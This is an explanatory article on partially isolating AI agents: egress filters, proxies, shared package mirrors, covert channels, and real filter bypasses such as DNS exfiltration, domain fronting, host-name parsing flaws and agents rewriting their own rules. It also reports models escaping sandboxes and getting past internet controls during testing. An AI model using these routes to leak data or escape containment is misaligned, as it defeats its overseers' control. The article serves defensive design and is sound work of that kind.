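# Partial isolation of AI agents: allowing internal communication while blocking external reach

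## What partial isolation means and why systems use it

Partial isolation lets AI agents communicate with named parties inside a boundary and with nothing outside it. The agents may exchange messages and files, install software packages and call a language model, but they cannot reach the internet. Designers use partial isolation because an agent with no connections often cannot finish its task, while one with open network access can send data anywhere. The underlying problem is how to run an untrusted program without letting it leak what it learns. Computer scientists have worked on this since the early 1970s, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

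An *agent* is a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) takes from the programmer Simon Willison. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, splits the loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions, such as running a command or sending a request, and returns the results to the model. What an agent can affect therefore depends on where those actions run and what that place connects to.

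That place is usually a *sandbox*, which the US standards agency NIST defines in its glossary entry *Sandbox* as "a restricted, controlled execution environment" that keeps software away from every resource it isn't authorised to use. Sandboxes vary in strength. A *container* is a group of ordinary processes that the operating system limits to their own files and network connections, but it shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the host computer. A *virtual machine* is a simulated computer with its own kernel, so code that takes over that kernel must still break through the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, to reach the host. The choice also affects speed. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists start-up times of about 300 milliseconds for a Docker container, 100 for a slimmed-down virtual machine called Firecracker, and 6 for the paper's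 own tool, which confines a single process. These delays add up because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute.

*Egress* is traffic that leaves the boundary. An *allowlist* is a list of permitted destinations, with all others blocked. A *proxy* makes outside connections on an agent's behalf and can block them. A *broker* relays every message between agents inside the boundary and can check, limit and record each one.

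### Two requirements on a graph

The design goal is easiest to state as a drawing. Make each component a point, and draw an arrow from one point to another wherever the first can send information to the second. Some points lie outside the boundary. The designer also writes down a list $N$ of the connections that the work needs. A partially isolated system then has to meet two requirements:

1. For every connection $(u, v)$ in $N$, the arrow $u \to v$ exists.
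2. For every agent $a$ and every outside system $o$, no path leads from $a$ to $o$, whatever its length.

The second requirement rules out the direct arrow $a \to o$, which a firewall around the agent's sandbox blocks. It also rules out $a \to s \to o$, where $s$ is a service the agent is allowed to use. An indirect route like this is called a *transitive path*, and inspecting the agent's own sandbox will not reveal it.

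For the second requirement, an arrow has to mean that information can move from one machine to another by any means. Drawing arrows only between machines that can exchange packets, the small addressed chunks in which networks move data, would be too narrow. *Verifying Isolation Properties in the Presence of Middleboxes* (Panda, Lahav and colleagues, 2014) showed why. It distinguished isolation of packets from isolation of content, because a cache (a store of recently used data) can pass one machine's content to another even when the two cannot exchange packets. Arrows also need a direction. The paper allows for content that may flow from one host to another but not back, and a boundary that admits software updates but lets nothing out allows flow in only one direction.

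For example, a planner agent, a coder agent and a tester agent have to repair a faulty program. Each runs in its own sandbox, and they share three services.

| Component | Its job | Where its information can go |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Divides up the work | Broker, gateway |
| Coder | Writes code, installs packages | Broker, mirror, gateway |
| Tester | Installs and runs the result | Broker, mirror, gateway |
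| Message broker | Carries messages and files between agents | The three agents |
| Package mirror | Keeps local copies of public software packages | Coder, tester, the internet |
| Model gateway | Passes prompts to the language model, returns its answers | The three agents, the model |

No agent in the table has an outside connection, and an administrator who checked the three sandboxes one by one would find each configured correctly. The problem is in the mirror's row. When the coder asks for a package that the mirror does not hold, the mirror fetches it from the internet, so the coder can control when the mirror connects outward and, at least partly, what it requests. This creates the path coder → mirror → internet. The planner cannot contact the mirror directly, but it can send messages to the coder, so it also has a path: planner → broker → coder → mirror → internet. That path is two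 steps longer and requires the coder's cooperation.

One remedy is to remove the arrow by filling the mirror beforehand with a fixed set of packages and disconnecting it from the internet while the agents work. This meets the first requirement less fully, because agents can't get a package that nobody thought to include. The alternative is to keep the arrow and rely on the mirror to pass nothing outward that an agent could use as a message. Isolation then depends on the mirror's software working correctly, because the network layout no longer guarantees it.

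It can also be unclear whether the gateway to the model is internal, and designers tend to settle this by definition. If the model runs on hardware inside the boundary, prompts stay inside. If another company hosts it elsewhere, every prompt crosses the boundary. In *KAIROS*, a monitoring system for coding agents, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) count the link to the model provider as internal and assume that the provider does not collude with an attacker. They note that this assumption is unnecessary if the model runs inside the boundary. Their choice is reasonable, and hard to avoid for anyone who wants to use the strongest commercial models, but it places another company's data centre inside the boundary.

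### Why not cut every connection

Total isolation is fine for some jobs, such as running a script that sorts a list. But most of the work now given to agents needs network access, which Wang and Zheng call "essential but dangerous". A coding agent has to reach a model, a package registry and often documentation. Modern programs depend on libraries that other people wrote, and an agent that cannot install them cannot build or test most real software.

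Agents that work in teams also need to communicate internally. In March, Kubernetes (2026), an open-source project for running containers across many machines, presented an extension called Agent Sandbox. Its listed features include strong isolation for untrusted code, with kernel and network separation, and a stable hostname for every sandbox so that agents can find and talk to each other. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a research set-up with similar aims. OpenAI disabled internet access for some tasks but gave the sandboxes an internally hosted package service, which itself had internet access to download packages. In a fraction of runs, OpenAI also let agents delegate work to other agents and communicate with them.

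To test whether a model can move from one compromised computer to another, an evaluator must supply at least two connected computers. The documentation for Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists creating network hosts for cybersecurity tests as one use of sandboxes. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* supports groups of containers, larger simulated environments and full virtual machines. It rates isolation separately for tools, host and network, so a test can let the agent use tools and run code freely while blocking access to the outside network. UK AISI used a nearly minimal form of partial isolation in one experiment, initially blocking all external network access except for internal proxies to language models.

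Security is also an argument for internal connections. An agent has what the field calls the "lethal trifecta" when it can read private data, sees text from strangers and can communicate externally. Someone who plants instructions in that text may get the agent to send the data out. Wang and Zheng argue that a tighter sandbox around the agent does not help much, because a legitimate step often needs all three. They instead divide the task into stages with different permissions. The stage that reads untrusted text has no network access, the stage with network access never sees that text, and data crosses between them only through an explicit pipe. This defence needs some internal connection, but the separation achieves little if a stage accepts anything the previous one sends through the pipe.

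### Three threats of different strength

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks of agents by origin: a user who misuses the agent, a model that misbehaves on its own, and an outside attacker. Someone building a boundary will find it more useful to ask how hard anything will try to get past it.

Isolation can also fail without any pressure on it, through a *configuration mistake* such as a rule that is too broad or a forgotten service that still has a route outside. Such mistakes are common in agent software. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source assistants and found that several protections failed in practice, and that safe operation took detailed system knowledge and careful configuration. Only one of the four, Nvidia's NemoClaw, filtered network traffic thoroughly. Organisational gaps make these mistakes last. *Exploring Systems-Thinking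 Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reviews the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish, along with related regulation. These documents list sandboxing as a control but don't specify who writes the rules that the sandbox enforces. If nobody has that job, nobody is placed to notice the rules loosening a little with each change. Refusing all connections by default and routinely testing every connection do much to protect against plain mistakes.

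An *agent misled by text it reads* is a harder case. Language models do not reliably separate the instructions they should follow from the material they are working on, so a sentence in a web page, a package's description or a colleague's message can redirect them. This is called prompt injection. The attacker is outside the system, but the agent acts for him with permissions it legitimately holds. Better models resist more often. Anthropic reports that in one benchmark, single attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time, but the rate rose to 5 to 6% when the attacker had a hundred attempts and could adapt.

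Hempel and colleagues defend against prompt injection from outside the model. Their monitor releases actions that a written policy clearly permits and holds doubtful ones for a second model or a person to decide, while the agent continues with a provisional copy. On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, the monitor cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7% with no loss of useful work. A stricter version that refused every doubtful action was about as secure but completed only 42.7% of the harmless tasks, compared with 85.1% for the full system. Injected text can also spread between agents in a team. If the coding agent reads a poisoned package description and passes the instruction on, the testing agent receives it from a trusted source, and Anthropic warns that systems may trust such messages more than raw text from outside.

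The third threat is *an agent that searches persistently for a way out*. It need not be malicious. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and it expects more capable models to be better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. In August 2025, UK AISI still described accidental damage as its primary concern and defences against models that attack their sandboxes as ongoing research. Less than a year later, models under test at OpenAI got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Because such an agent can try repeatedly, a filter that is excellent against a misled agent with one chance may be close to useless against it. If a control fails once in a thousand attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a thousand attempts is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%.

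For this reason Hempel and colleagues distinguish two properties. *Authorization*, the decision about which actions to release, rests on the assumption that an agent may follow planted instructions but does not deliberately disguise where its data came from. Against a fully adversarial agent they claim only *confinement*, meaning that every effect on the outside passes the monitor, nothing becomes irreversible before release, and a refused action never becomes visible outside. Confinement does not guarantee that the monitor releases the right things. It also requires that the monitored channels be the only channels and that the host and the monitor work correctly. Their analysis excludes covert channels and escape from the isolation layer. Wang and Zheng likewise exclude kernel flaws and side channels, which are unintended leaks from a component that is not cooperating with the observer.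 Such exclusions are normal in security research, but a persistent agent would have reason to look for weaknesses in the excluded areas.

### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson of Xerox posed, for ordinary programs, the question of what such an agent could use. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that somebody else owns. Access controls can stop the service from reading the customer's other files, but they do not stop it from passing the data it was given to the service's owner, and the customer may never find out. Lampson called preventing this the confinement problem. He asked only that no confined program be able to leak data, even if confinement stopped some programs from working.

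Lampson's simplest sufficient rule was total isolation: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." He rejected it as "quite impractical" because even requests to the operating system count as calls, and programs cannot run without them. He instead proposed a rule of transitivity, under which any program that a confined program calls must be either confined or trusted. A program is trusted if the customer believes it will neither leak the data nor help a confined caller leak it.

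In the example of the three agents, the mirror reaches the internet, so it is not confined and the rule requires it to be trusted in Lampson's demanding sense. A mirror that fetches whatever its callers request does not meet that standard, even if its makers are honest. Lampson also assumed that a confined program keeps no memory between calls, since a program with a memory can collect data now and hand it over later. That assumption fits agents badly, because they keep notes, files and conversation histories, and a team could hardly work without them.

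Lampson listed seven possible leaks and sorted the channels behind them into three classes:

- *Storage channels* use anything the operating system keeps that the service can write and an unconfined program can read. Five of the seven examples belong here, from ordinary files and messages to the lock that stops two programs from using a file at once, whose state one program can change and another can observe.
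- *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the service is supposed to produce. His example was the bill, which has to reach the owner and whose figures could carry a few bits, perhaps tens of bits, of the customer's data.
- *Covert channels* are, in his words, "not intended for information transfer at all". A service can vary how heavily it loads the computer, and another program running at the same time can notice the change in speed.

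He thought storage channels were hard to identify completely but fairly easy to close once identified. For the other two classes, he wanted the customer to determine what goes into the channel and the operating system to enforce that choice, slowing the program down if necessary. Where that was too inefficient, he suggested limiting the channel's capacity, the maximum rate at which it can reliably carry information. In an agent team, the legitimate class has the most channels. It includes messages through the broker, package requests to the mirror and prompts to the gateway, which the design cannot simply abolish.

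Later work uses these terms differently. Lampson treated storage channels and covert channels as separate categories in 1973. *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen's 1999 retrospective, notes that researchers had come to call both storage and timing channels covert, and to treat the misuse of legitimate channels as "information hiding". NIST likewise has an entry for *covert storage channel*. The term "covert channel" now usually refers to any means of communication that a cooperating sender and receiver use but that the system's designers did not intend. Millen also mentions hardware-based examples that carried thousands of bits per second.

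*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, uses a definition in which a covert channel transfers information in a way that violates the system's security policy. The same signal can therefore be covert under one policy and authorised under another. If a policy forbids all contact between two programs, any signal between them is a violation, but a policy that permits messages in one direction may allow some of those signals. Under partial isolation, a hidden signal between the planner and the coder can do harm even though they are allowed to talk, because the policy allows them to talk only through the broker, and a signal that bypasses the broker escapes all its checks, limits and records.

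## Filtering outbound traffic, and how filters have failed

An egress filter blocks direct connections from an agent's sandbox to outside systems, except those that a rule permits. Some systems have had no such filter. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's platform for building agents whose containers had no outbound restrictions when IBM researchers tested them in 2025. The leading coding agents ship with filters, but researchers have found ways around some of them.

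### One request, step by step

Suppose the coder agent runs a command that tries to open a page on a documentation site over HTTPS. In a full design, the request passes through six points, and different information about it is available at each one.

1. The command starts inside a private *network namespace*, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own network interfaces, routes and firewall rules. Nothing judges the destination yet. If the only route out of the namespace leads to the proxy, any attempt to go another way simply fails. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works like this. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a single local socket, a connection point between programs on one computer, that leads to a proxy outside the sandbox.
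2. A firewall applies a *default-deny* rule, which refuses every packet that no other rule permits. The firewall has numeric addresses, port numbers (which distinguish the services on one machine) and the protocol to go on, but no host names and no readable content.
3. The command needs the site's numeric address, so it asks a *resolver*, a program that looks up host names in the internet's directory, DNS. The resolver receives the name and can refuse to answer. It has no information about what the command will request afterwards. In some designs the proxy does the lookup, and the sandbox needs no resolver.
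4. The proxy compares the host name and port with its policy. If it only forwards encrypted data, it can judge nothing else. If it decrypts the request and encrypts it again for the onward journey, it can also judge the method (roughly, whether the request reads or writes), the path on the site and the content.
5. Before opening the outside connection, the proxy can check the address behind the name. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, refuses a name that leads to a local or private network even if the name is on the allowlist, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. This stops an outside-looking name from leading to an internal service.
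6. The proxy writes a log entry. In Docker's *Network policies*, which covers an earlier version of that company's filter, each entry gives the sandbox, the host and port, the matching rule, the latest access time and a running count. A log blocks nothing, and a count of 15 approved requests does not reveal what they carried.

Docker builds a similar sequence around a small virtual machine for each agent. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a proxy on the host computer, outside the virtual machine, that handles all outgoing traffic over TCP, the protocol that web pages and most other services use to make connections. The sandbox's resolver also enforces the network policy, so it doesn't resolve forbidden names. The sandboxes have no direct network connection to one another, so a team of agents spread across them needs a shared service to exchange messages.

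Programs usually get proxy settings from environment variables, which they can ignore, so they have to use the proxy only when no other route exists. Codex has separate switches for network access and for its filtering proxy. According to OpenAI, the proxy setting does nothing when network access is off, which is the default. When network access is on and the proxy is off, commands have unrestricted direct access. A list of permitted domains therefore has no effect unless the proxy is also on.

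### Addresses, names and requests

Filters differ in what their rules match, and a rule can only separate destinations that look different at that level.

| The rule matches | It suits | It cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Address and port | Internal services with fixed addresses | Unrelated sites that share an address |
| Host name | Outside services whose addresses change | Different customers, projects or files on one host |
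| Method and path | Narrow uses, such as downloads from one folder | An ordinary permitted request from one that carries hidden data |

Where address rules fit, they are robust, because the firewall can apply them to every packet, whichever program sent it, without relying on a name supplied by the sandbox. They work badly for large outside services such as model providers and package registries, which may answer from many addresses, change them as demand shifts and share them with other customers of the same hosting company. A fixed list blocks a service when its address changes, and may keep permitting the old address after somebody else has taken it over. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), an October reference architecture for running agents on Kubernetes, requires name-based rules instead of address rules for outside services because their addresses change.

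At the network layer, software enforces a name-based rule by watching the answers to name lookups and opening the firewall to the addresses that belong to permitted names. Podala Narasimha compares the limits of this method across the three big cloud companies. Google's Kubernetes service handles at most 50 addresses for each name. Microsoft sells name filtering as an add-on and notes that performance may suffer above roughly 1,000 requests a second per pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs. Amazon's built-in network policy can't match names, so its customers have to install another networking layer, such as the open-source Cilium, or force traffic through a proxy. A private link to the model provider avoids some of these problems, because the allowlist can then contain a private address. Podala Narasimha's architecture is a design on paper, with no reported measurements of attack rates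 or running costs.

The same domain rules can also have opposite effects in different products. In Codex, a rule that denies a domain always overrides one that allows it. In Docker's earlier filter, the most specific rule took priority, so an administrator could block a whole domain and still allow one host within it. Docker also used the term "allowlist mode" for a policy that permitted everything except listed exceptions, the reverse of the usual meaning, and made that mode the default for new sandboxes. Docker has since replaced it and now describes a deny-by-default policy.

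Rules about methods and paths are the most precise. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes an option for the cloud version of Codex that permits only three web methods, all meant for reading, and blocks those that send or change data. This stops ordinary uploads, but data can still get out, because even a read request contains text that the sender chose and the server receives. Such a filter therefore helps more against a misled agent than against a persistent one.

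To apply such rules to encrypted traffic, the proxy has to decrypt it. Claude Code's proxy filters by the host name that the client supplies, without decrypting the traffic, and Anthropic's *Sandboxing* tells users who need more to install their own decrypting proxy. Docker's proxy decrypts traffic, which requires the sandbox to trust a certificate from the proxy. Some programs reject that certificate because they accept only the one from the server they expect. Docker's earlier filter offered a bypass that let these programs' traffic through without inspection. A decrypting proxy also handles every password and document in readable form, so a break-in there could do more damage than one at a proxy that only forwards traffic.

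Operators can also limit internet access to the period before the agent starts. Cloud Codex runs a setup phase with internet access, in which scripts install the software the task needs, and then starts the agent with the internet off by default. Vercel, another sandbox provider, similarly recommends fetching the data, then locking down the network, and only then starting the untrusted process. This method depends on someone predicting what the task needs, so it works poorly when an agent discovers halfway through that it needs another library.

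Some designs ask a person to approve destinations that couldn't be predicted. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a policy for its own staff's use of Codex that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Claude Code prompts the user when a command asks for a new domain. A team of agents running overnight, with no one there to answer, would have to wait or lose the request. Frequent prompts also tire people. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue and gives it as a reason for setting limits in advance.

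### The exception for the model, and where to keep its key

If another company hosts the model, the filter needs an exception for that company's interface. Podala Narasimha's sample policy for agents permits name lookups, an internal gateway to the agents' tools, and a single model endpoint (the host that accepts prompts). The sandboxes that run generated code normally get no outside access. This division is useful because the harness has to call the model but the code the agent writes usually doesn't, so only the harness needs the exception.

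Data leaves through this opening by design. Anything the agent has read may go into a prompt, and the filter cannot distinguish a prompt containing a customer database from one containing a grammar question. Podala Narasimha lists the model channel as a remaining risk, to be handled through contracts, rules about where the provider stores data, and removing sensitive material before it enters the agent's context. These measures are reasonable against careless disclosure, but they rely on the provider and replace a technical guarantee with a legal one.

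The provider may also have its own connections to the internet. Codex can search the web through a tool that is separate from its commands' network access. By default, the tool returns results from a cache that OpenAI maintains, but users can switch to live pages. With live search, an agent whose sandbox has no outbound route can still cause a request to an outside site through the provider. OpenAI explains the default mainly as protection against instructions planted on live pages, but the cache also removes this indirect path. OpenAI's managed settings for its own staff permit only the cached version.

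Calling a hosted model requires a credential, normally a secret key that identifies the paying account. If the key sits inside the sandbox, any code that the agent runs can read it, including a malicious package. Docker's *Architecture* shows how to avoid this:

1. The agent prepares its request with a placeholder where the key should be.
2. The request leaves the virtual machine and reaches the proxy on the host.
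3. The proxy checks whether the policy permits the destination.
4. Only then does the proxy fetch the real key and put it in place of the placeholder.
5. The provider's answer returns through the proxy, and the key stays on the host.

Because step 3 comes before step 4, the proxy never attaches the key to a request for a forbidden destination. Cloud Codex makes other secrets available during setup but removes them before the agent starts.

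Keeping a key outside the sandbox prevents processes inside from stealing it, but they can still send requests that the proxy will sign with it. Docker's handling of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, has the same limit. The private keys stay on the host, but Docker forwards signing requests to it by default, so any process in the sandbox can authenticate with them. Operators who don't need this forwarding should turn it off.

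Attaching the key at the proxy can also limit the exception to one customer's account. A model provider serves many customers from one host, so a host-name rule can't show which account a request belongs to. To enforce the limit, the proxy must supply the key itself and reject any key that the sandbox supplies.

### Name lookups that go around the filter

A sandbox that blocks all connections but allows lookups of any domain name can still send information out. When the local resolver cannot answer a lookup, it forwards the query to other servers, and the query can reach one run by the domain's owner, who then receives the name.

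Docker's "internal" networks had this weakness, although Docker's documentation had stated that the setting would "completely isolate" containers from external communication. Ubuntu's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2024-29018*, explains the cause. Docker's background service received the container's lookups and forwarded them from the host's own network, so they got out even though the container had no outward route. OSV's *GHSA-mq39-4gv4-mvpx* (2024) dates the advisory to 20 March 2024 and rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10, or medium.

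The patched releases no longer forward lookups from internal networks to outside servers. Users who could not update could change a setting so that lookups started inside the container's own network, where they failed because there was no route out. Docker Desktop, the version for personal computers, was not affected because it runs its resolver differently. Docker says its developers first proposed the fix in public because they did not originally see a security problem, but the promise of complete isolation made an advisory necessary.

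Two years later the same weakness turned up in Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter, which runs code for agents in the cloud. Amazon had advertised its "Sandbox" mode as completely isolated, with no external access. BeyondTrust (2026), a security company, reported on 16 March that the mode still permitted public name lookups, and that an outsider could use them to extract data and direct code running inside. Amazon's documentation then described "limited external network access", as VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* noted. On 22 April, BeyondTrust added that Amazon had taken further steps and that data could no longer be extracted this way.

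An independent retest of all the relevant network modes on 26 April confirmed that Amazon had tightened Sandbox mode (haitmg.pl, 2026). According to the same post, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had found the problem separately and begun disclosing it to Amazon in November 2025. Both teams found it in a service built solely to run untrusted code.

The remedy is to make the resolver part of the filter, so that it answers for permitted names and internal services and refuses to forward any other query. Alternatively, the proxy can do all lookups, after checking each name. Podala Narasimha's sample policy limits an agent's outside connections to one model endpoint but lets the agent look up any name. The author describes the sample as illustrative, and a cluster's resolver might refuse outside names for other reasons. Anyone who copies the policy should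 narrow the lookup rule to match the connection rule.

### Permitted destinations that relay or store data

Some filters leak data even when they work as configured, because they permit hosts that many people share. For example, any user can publish files on a public code-hosting site, and any customer can create a storage area on a cloud storage service. If an agent can write to such a host and an outsider can read from it, the permitted connection is the first step of a transitive path from the agent to the outsider.

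No software is faulty here, so this weakness seldom gets an advisory number, and vendors document it as a warning instead. Docker and Anthropic both give github.com, the largest code-hosting site, as an example of a domain too broad to be safe. Vendors' own default settings show how hard this advice is to follow. Docker's current defaults allow some broad groups of hosts, and Docker notes that the entry for Google's APIs covers many services besides AI. Cloud Codex offers a ready-made list of about 70 domains for downloading software, including github.com, google.com, microsoft.com and azure.com, which belongs to a cloud platform that anyone can rent. Such a list saves an operator a day of trial and error, which may justify the risk for ordinary coding with harmless data, but it does not provide partial isolation.

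A hosting network can also relay traffic past a filter, because many sites share its servers and the host name visible on the outside of an encrypted connection need not match the one in the request inside. Exploiting this mismatch is called *domain fronting*. A filter that reads only the outer name may approve a connection that ends up at a site nobody permitted. Anthropic acknowledges this weakness in Claude Code's built-in proxy, and its remedy is a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic. That proxy should compare the two names and refuse the connection if they differ.

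Narrow rules help with both forms of relay. An operator can permit one storage area instead of a storage company's whole service, or replace a public site with an internal copy of the needed files (though a package mirror can also become a relay if it fetches on request). Cloud providers sell a further control. Google's service perimeters, as Podala Narasimha describes them, limit where data can flow among Google's services even when the sender holds valid credentials. This helps when a host-name rule can't tell accounts apart. For everything that remains on the list, Docker advises: "Only allow domains you trust with your data."

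### Names that two programs read differently

A name filter allows or blocks a request based on a piece of text, which other software then uses to make the connection. If the two programs interpret the text differently, the filter approves one destination and the connection goes to another.

Claude Code had a flaw of this type, which Anthropic has patched. According to a May 2026 SecurityWeek report, the researcher Aonan Guan found that its proxy's filter and the operating system differed in where they ended a host name. The filter matched the name to a permitted domain, while the operating system connected to a different host. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026), a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team, adds that an attacker could have combined the flaw with prompt injection to send out sensitive data.

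An earlier flaw in the same product came from a careless check of domain names. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages could contact certain trusted domains without asking the user. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026), the check looked only at how the name began. The end of a host name determines who controls it, so an attacker could register a domain that passed.

The general remedy is to interpret a name only once. The filter should convert the name to a strict standard form, reject it if it has characters that host names can't contain, compare complete parts of it, and pass the converted version to the code that makes the connection. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a similar step for the patterns in Codex's rules, which Codex trims, converts to lower case and strips of a final dot. Converting a name helps only if the connecting code uses the converted version, because that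 code may interpret the original differently from the filter.

Even when both programs read a name the same way, the connection can go to a different address from the one checked, because the name's owner controls which address it points to and can change it between the two steps. This attack is called *DNS rebinding*. Codex looks up each name before permitting it and blocks the request if the lookup fails or returns a private address. OpenAI calls this check best-effort and says it reduces the risk without removing it. A complete defence would connect to the address that the check approved, without a second lookup. OpenAI advises those who expect hostile name servers to enforce limits at a lower layer as well, which in practice means a firewall that blocks private addresses regardless of the name used.

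Filters can also apply their own rules incorrectly. Claude Code's sandbox treated a setting meant to block all outbound traffic as permission for all of it (CVE-2025-66479). Anthropic fixed the flaw on 26 November 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Users who chose the strictest setting got no filtering, and their agents would have kept working normally, with no sign of a fault. The safe convention is that an empty or missing list permits nothing. Codex follows this convention for domains. Once its filtering proxy is on, it blocks any outside destination that no rule allows.

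### Traffic and tools that the rules leave out

A web proxy filters only web traffic, so its rules do not apply to other protocols that have a route to the outside. Two that need particular attention are UDP, which sends packets without first setting up a connection, and ICMP, which carries network diagnostics and error reports. Both appear in ordinary traffic, so administrators may let them through out of habit.

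Besides Sandbox mode, Amazon's code interpreter can run in VPC mode, which attaches it to the customer's private cloud network. In the April retest, haitmg.pl found that DNS lookups could still carry data out of VPC mode unless the customer had added a separate product, the Route 53 Resolver DNS Firewall. Amazon's repair of Sandbox mode had not changed VPC mode. Data could therefore still have leaked from a customer who had restricted connections but did not know that lookups needed their own firewall.

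The remedy is to block every protocol that the filter can't check. Docker blocks ICMP, and it blocks outgoing UDP by default. An experimental option allows UDP and applies the network policy to its destinations. Codex is more permissive about UDP. Its filtering proxy also accepts traffic through SOCKS5, a general-purpose proxy protocol, and allows UDP over SOCKS5 unless the operator turns that off. The same principle applies to rules that restrict HTTP methods. A proxy that can't see inside an encrypted tunnel can't check whether a request reads or writes, so it should refuse the tunnel or decrypt it.

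For agents, the larger gap may be whole tools that the filter doesn't cover. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in file tools use a separate permission system, and when Claude Code controls the screen and mouse, it does so on the user's actual desktop. The page-fetching tool with the careless name check was also outside the sandbox, so tighter rules for shell commands would not have helped. Similarly, the permission profiles in OpenAI's Codex govern local commands but not app connectors, browser control or tool servers.

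Tool servers are especially easy to miss. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Docker lets users register MCP servers that run on the host, outside the agent's virtual machine. Those servers have the host's permissions, and the agent reaches them through a gateway whose policies are separate from the network proxy's. Docker tells users to treat such servers as trusted parts of the host. A system diagram should therefore show each tool server as a component with its own outgoing connections. In Podala Narasimha's stricter design, every tool call goes through one gateway that checks the arguments as well as the tool's name, and agents have no route even to the interface that controls the cluster.

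### Rules that the agent can change

A filter restrains an agent only if the agent cannot rewrite, disable or replace it. Many designs do not separate the filter from the agent enough to prevent this. Pirch and colleagues studied four open-source assistants and found that all four enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed untrusted input. Software that takes over the input-handling part then has as much power as the part meant to restrain it. Operating systems solved this problem long ago by keeping enforcement in the kernel, where ordinary programs cannot change it.

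Network rules and file rules depend on each other. Anthropic warns that an agent free to modify system files could use them to give itself network access. It might change a file that another program later runs outside the sandbox, where the filter does not apply. The risk exists even in an ordinary project folder. When Docker shares such a folder directly with an agent, the agent can edit build files, editor settings and scripts that run automatically when a developer saves a new version of the code. Some of those scripts do not appear in the usual list of changes. Docker also offers a mode in which the agent works on a private copy, and it advises users of the direct mode to review files as they would a stranger's contribution.

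Local sockets are another weakness. An operator may open one so that an agent can build containers, without realising that the socket controls Docker on the host. Anthropic's documentation warns that this effectively gives the agent access to the host, where the filter runs.

Some products include an official way around the sandbox. If the sandbox's restrictions cause a command to fail in Claude Code, the model may retry it outside the sandbox with the user's permission. This helps when a harmless tool won't run in the sandbox, but it makes the boundary depend on approval from a user who may be tired. Administrators can disable the option. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. Administrators should also turn on the separate setting that makes it refuse instead. On macOS, Codex refuses to run a command if the system cannot enforce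 the selected policy.

The filter should run outside the agent's sandbox, and the agent should not be able to change its settings. Codex keeps its configuration folder read-only even inside a workspace that the agent may otherwise edit. Podala Narasimha puts the platform team in charge of agents' cloud permissions, so that an agent with control over its own part of the cluster can't widen them. This also makes a specific team responsible for the rules, which Carlucci and colleagues found missing from developers' safety frameworks. A read-only folder will not protect a filter on the same machine if the agent can break out of its sandbox.

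Central control also guards against well-meaning users who loosen a rule to get a task done. Docker's *Governance* describes how an organisation's policy entirely replaces the rules on each developer's machine. If the organisation lets developers add their own rules, a check described in Docker's *Organization governance* rejects patterns broad enough to match everything. The central policy still has to be strict. Docker's hosted sandboxes apply a policy named Open until the account holder changes it. Because Docker combines the allow rules of every policy that applies, a narrow allowlist added alongside Open may restrict nothing.

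## Shared services inside the boundary

Every filter has to let some internal traffic through, because agents need services such as package mirrors, caches and common storage. These services are the hard part of partial isolation because many agents can reach the same one, and it may have its own connection to the internet. A single service can therefore connect agents that should be separate and link all of them to the outside. A package service at OpenAI did both in 2026. The case is unusually well documented, since OpenAI published a long technical report and three outside researchers published their own investigation.

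The two requirements set out earlier cover the connections that the work needs and the paths to the outside. They do not forbid extra paths between agents. Members of a team need to talk, but many systems also run thousands of agents at once on unrelated tasks, and those agents should have no contact. For them a designer has to add a third requirement:

3. For any two agents $a$ and $b$ in separate runs, no path leads from $a$ to $b$.

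A *run* is one attempt at one task, by one agent or team. A shared service $s$ breaks this requirement if $a$ can change something in it that $b$ can observe, because that creates the path $a \to s \to b$. With $n$ agents, one such service creates $n(n-1)$ one-way links. Roughly 1,200 agents ended up communicating through OpenAI's package service, which makes about 1.4 million links.

### What a mirror offers beyond downloads

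An agent can install a library by requesting a file from a plain file server. Most organisations instead run a *repository manager*, a product that also accepts uploads, handles many package formats, fetches missing packages from public registries, keeps user accounts, issues credentials and runs plug-ins. These extra functions are useful to human programmers, but an agent that only installs packages needs almost none of them, and each is something else that a persistent agent can try to exploit.

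Designs differ mainly in when the service connects outward and in what one agent can leave behind for another.

| Design | When it connects outward | What an agent can leave for others |
|---|---|---|
| Repository that accepts uploads and fetches on demand | When an agent asks for something it lacks | Whole files |
| Cache that fetches on demand, without uploads | When an agent asks for something it lacks | Traces of what it asked for |
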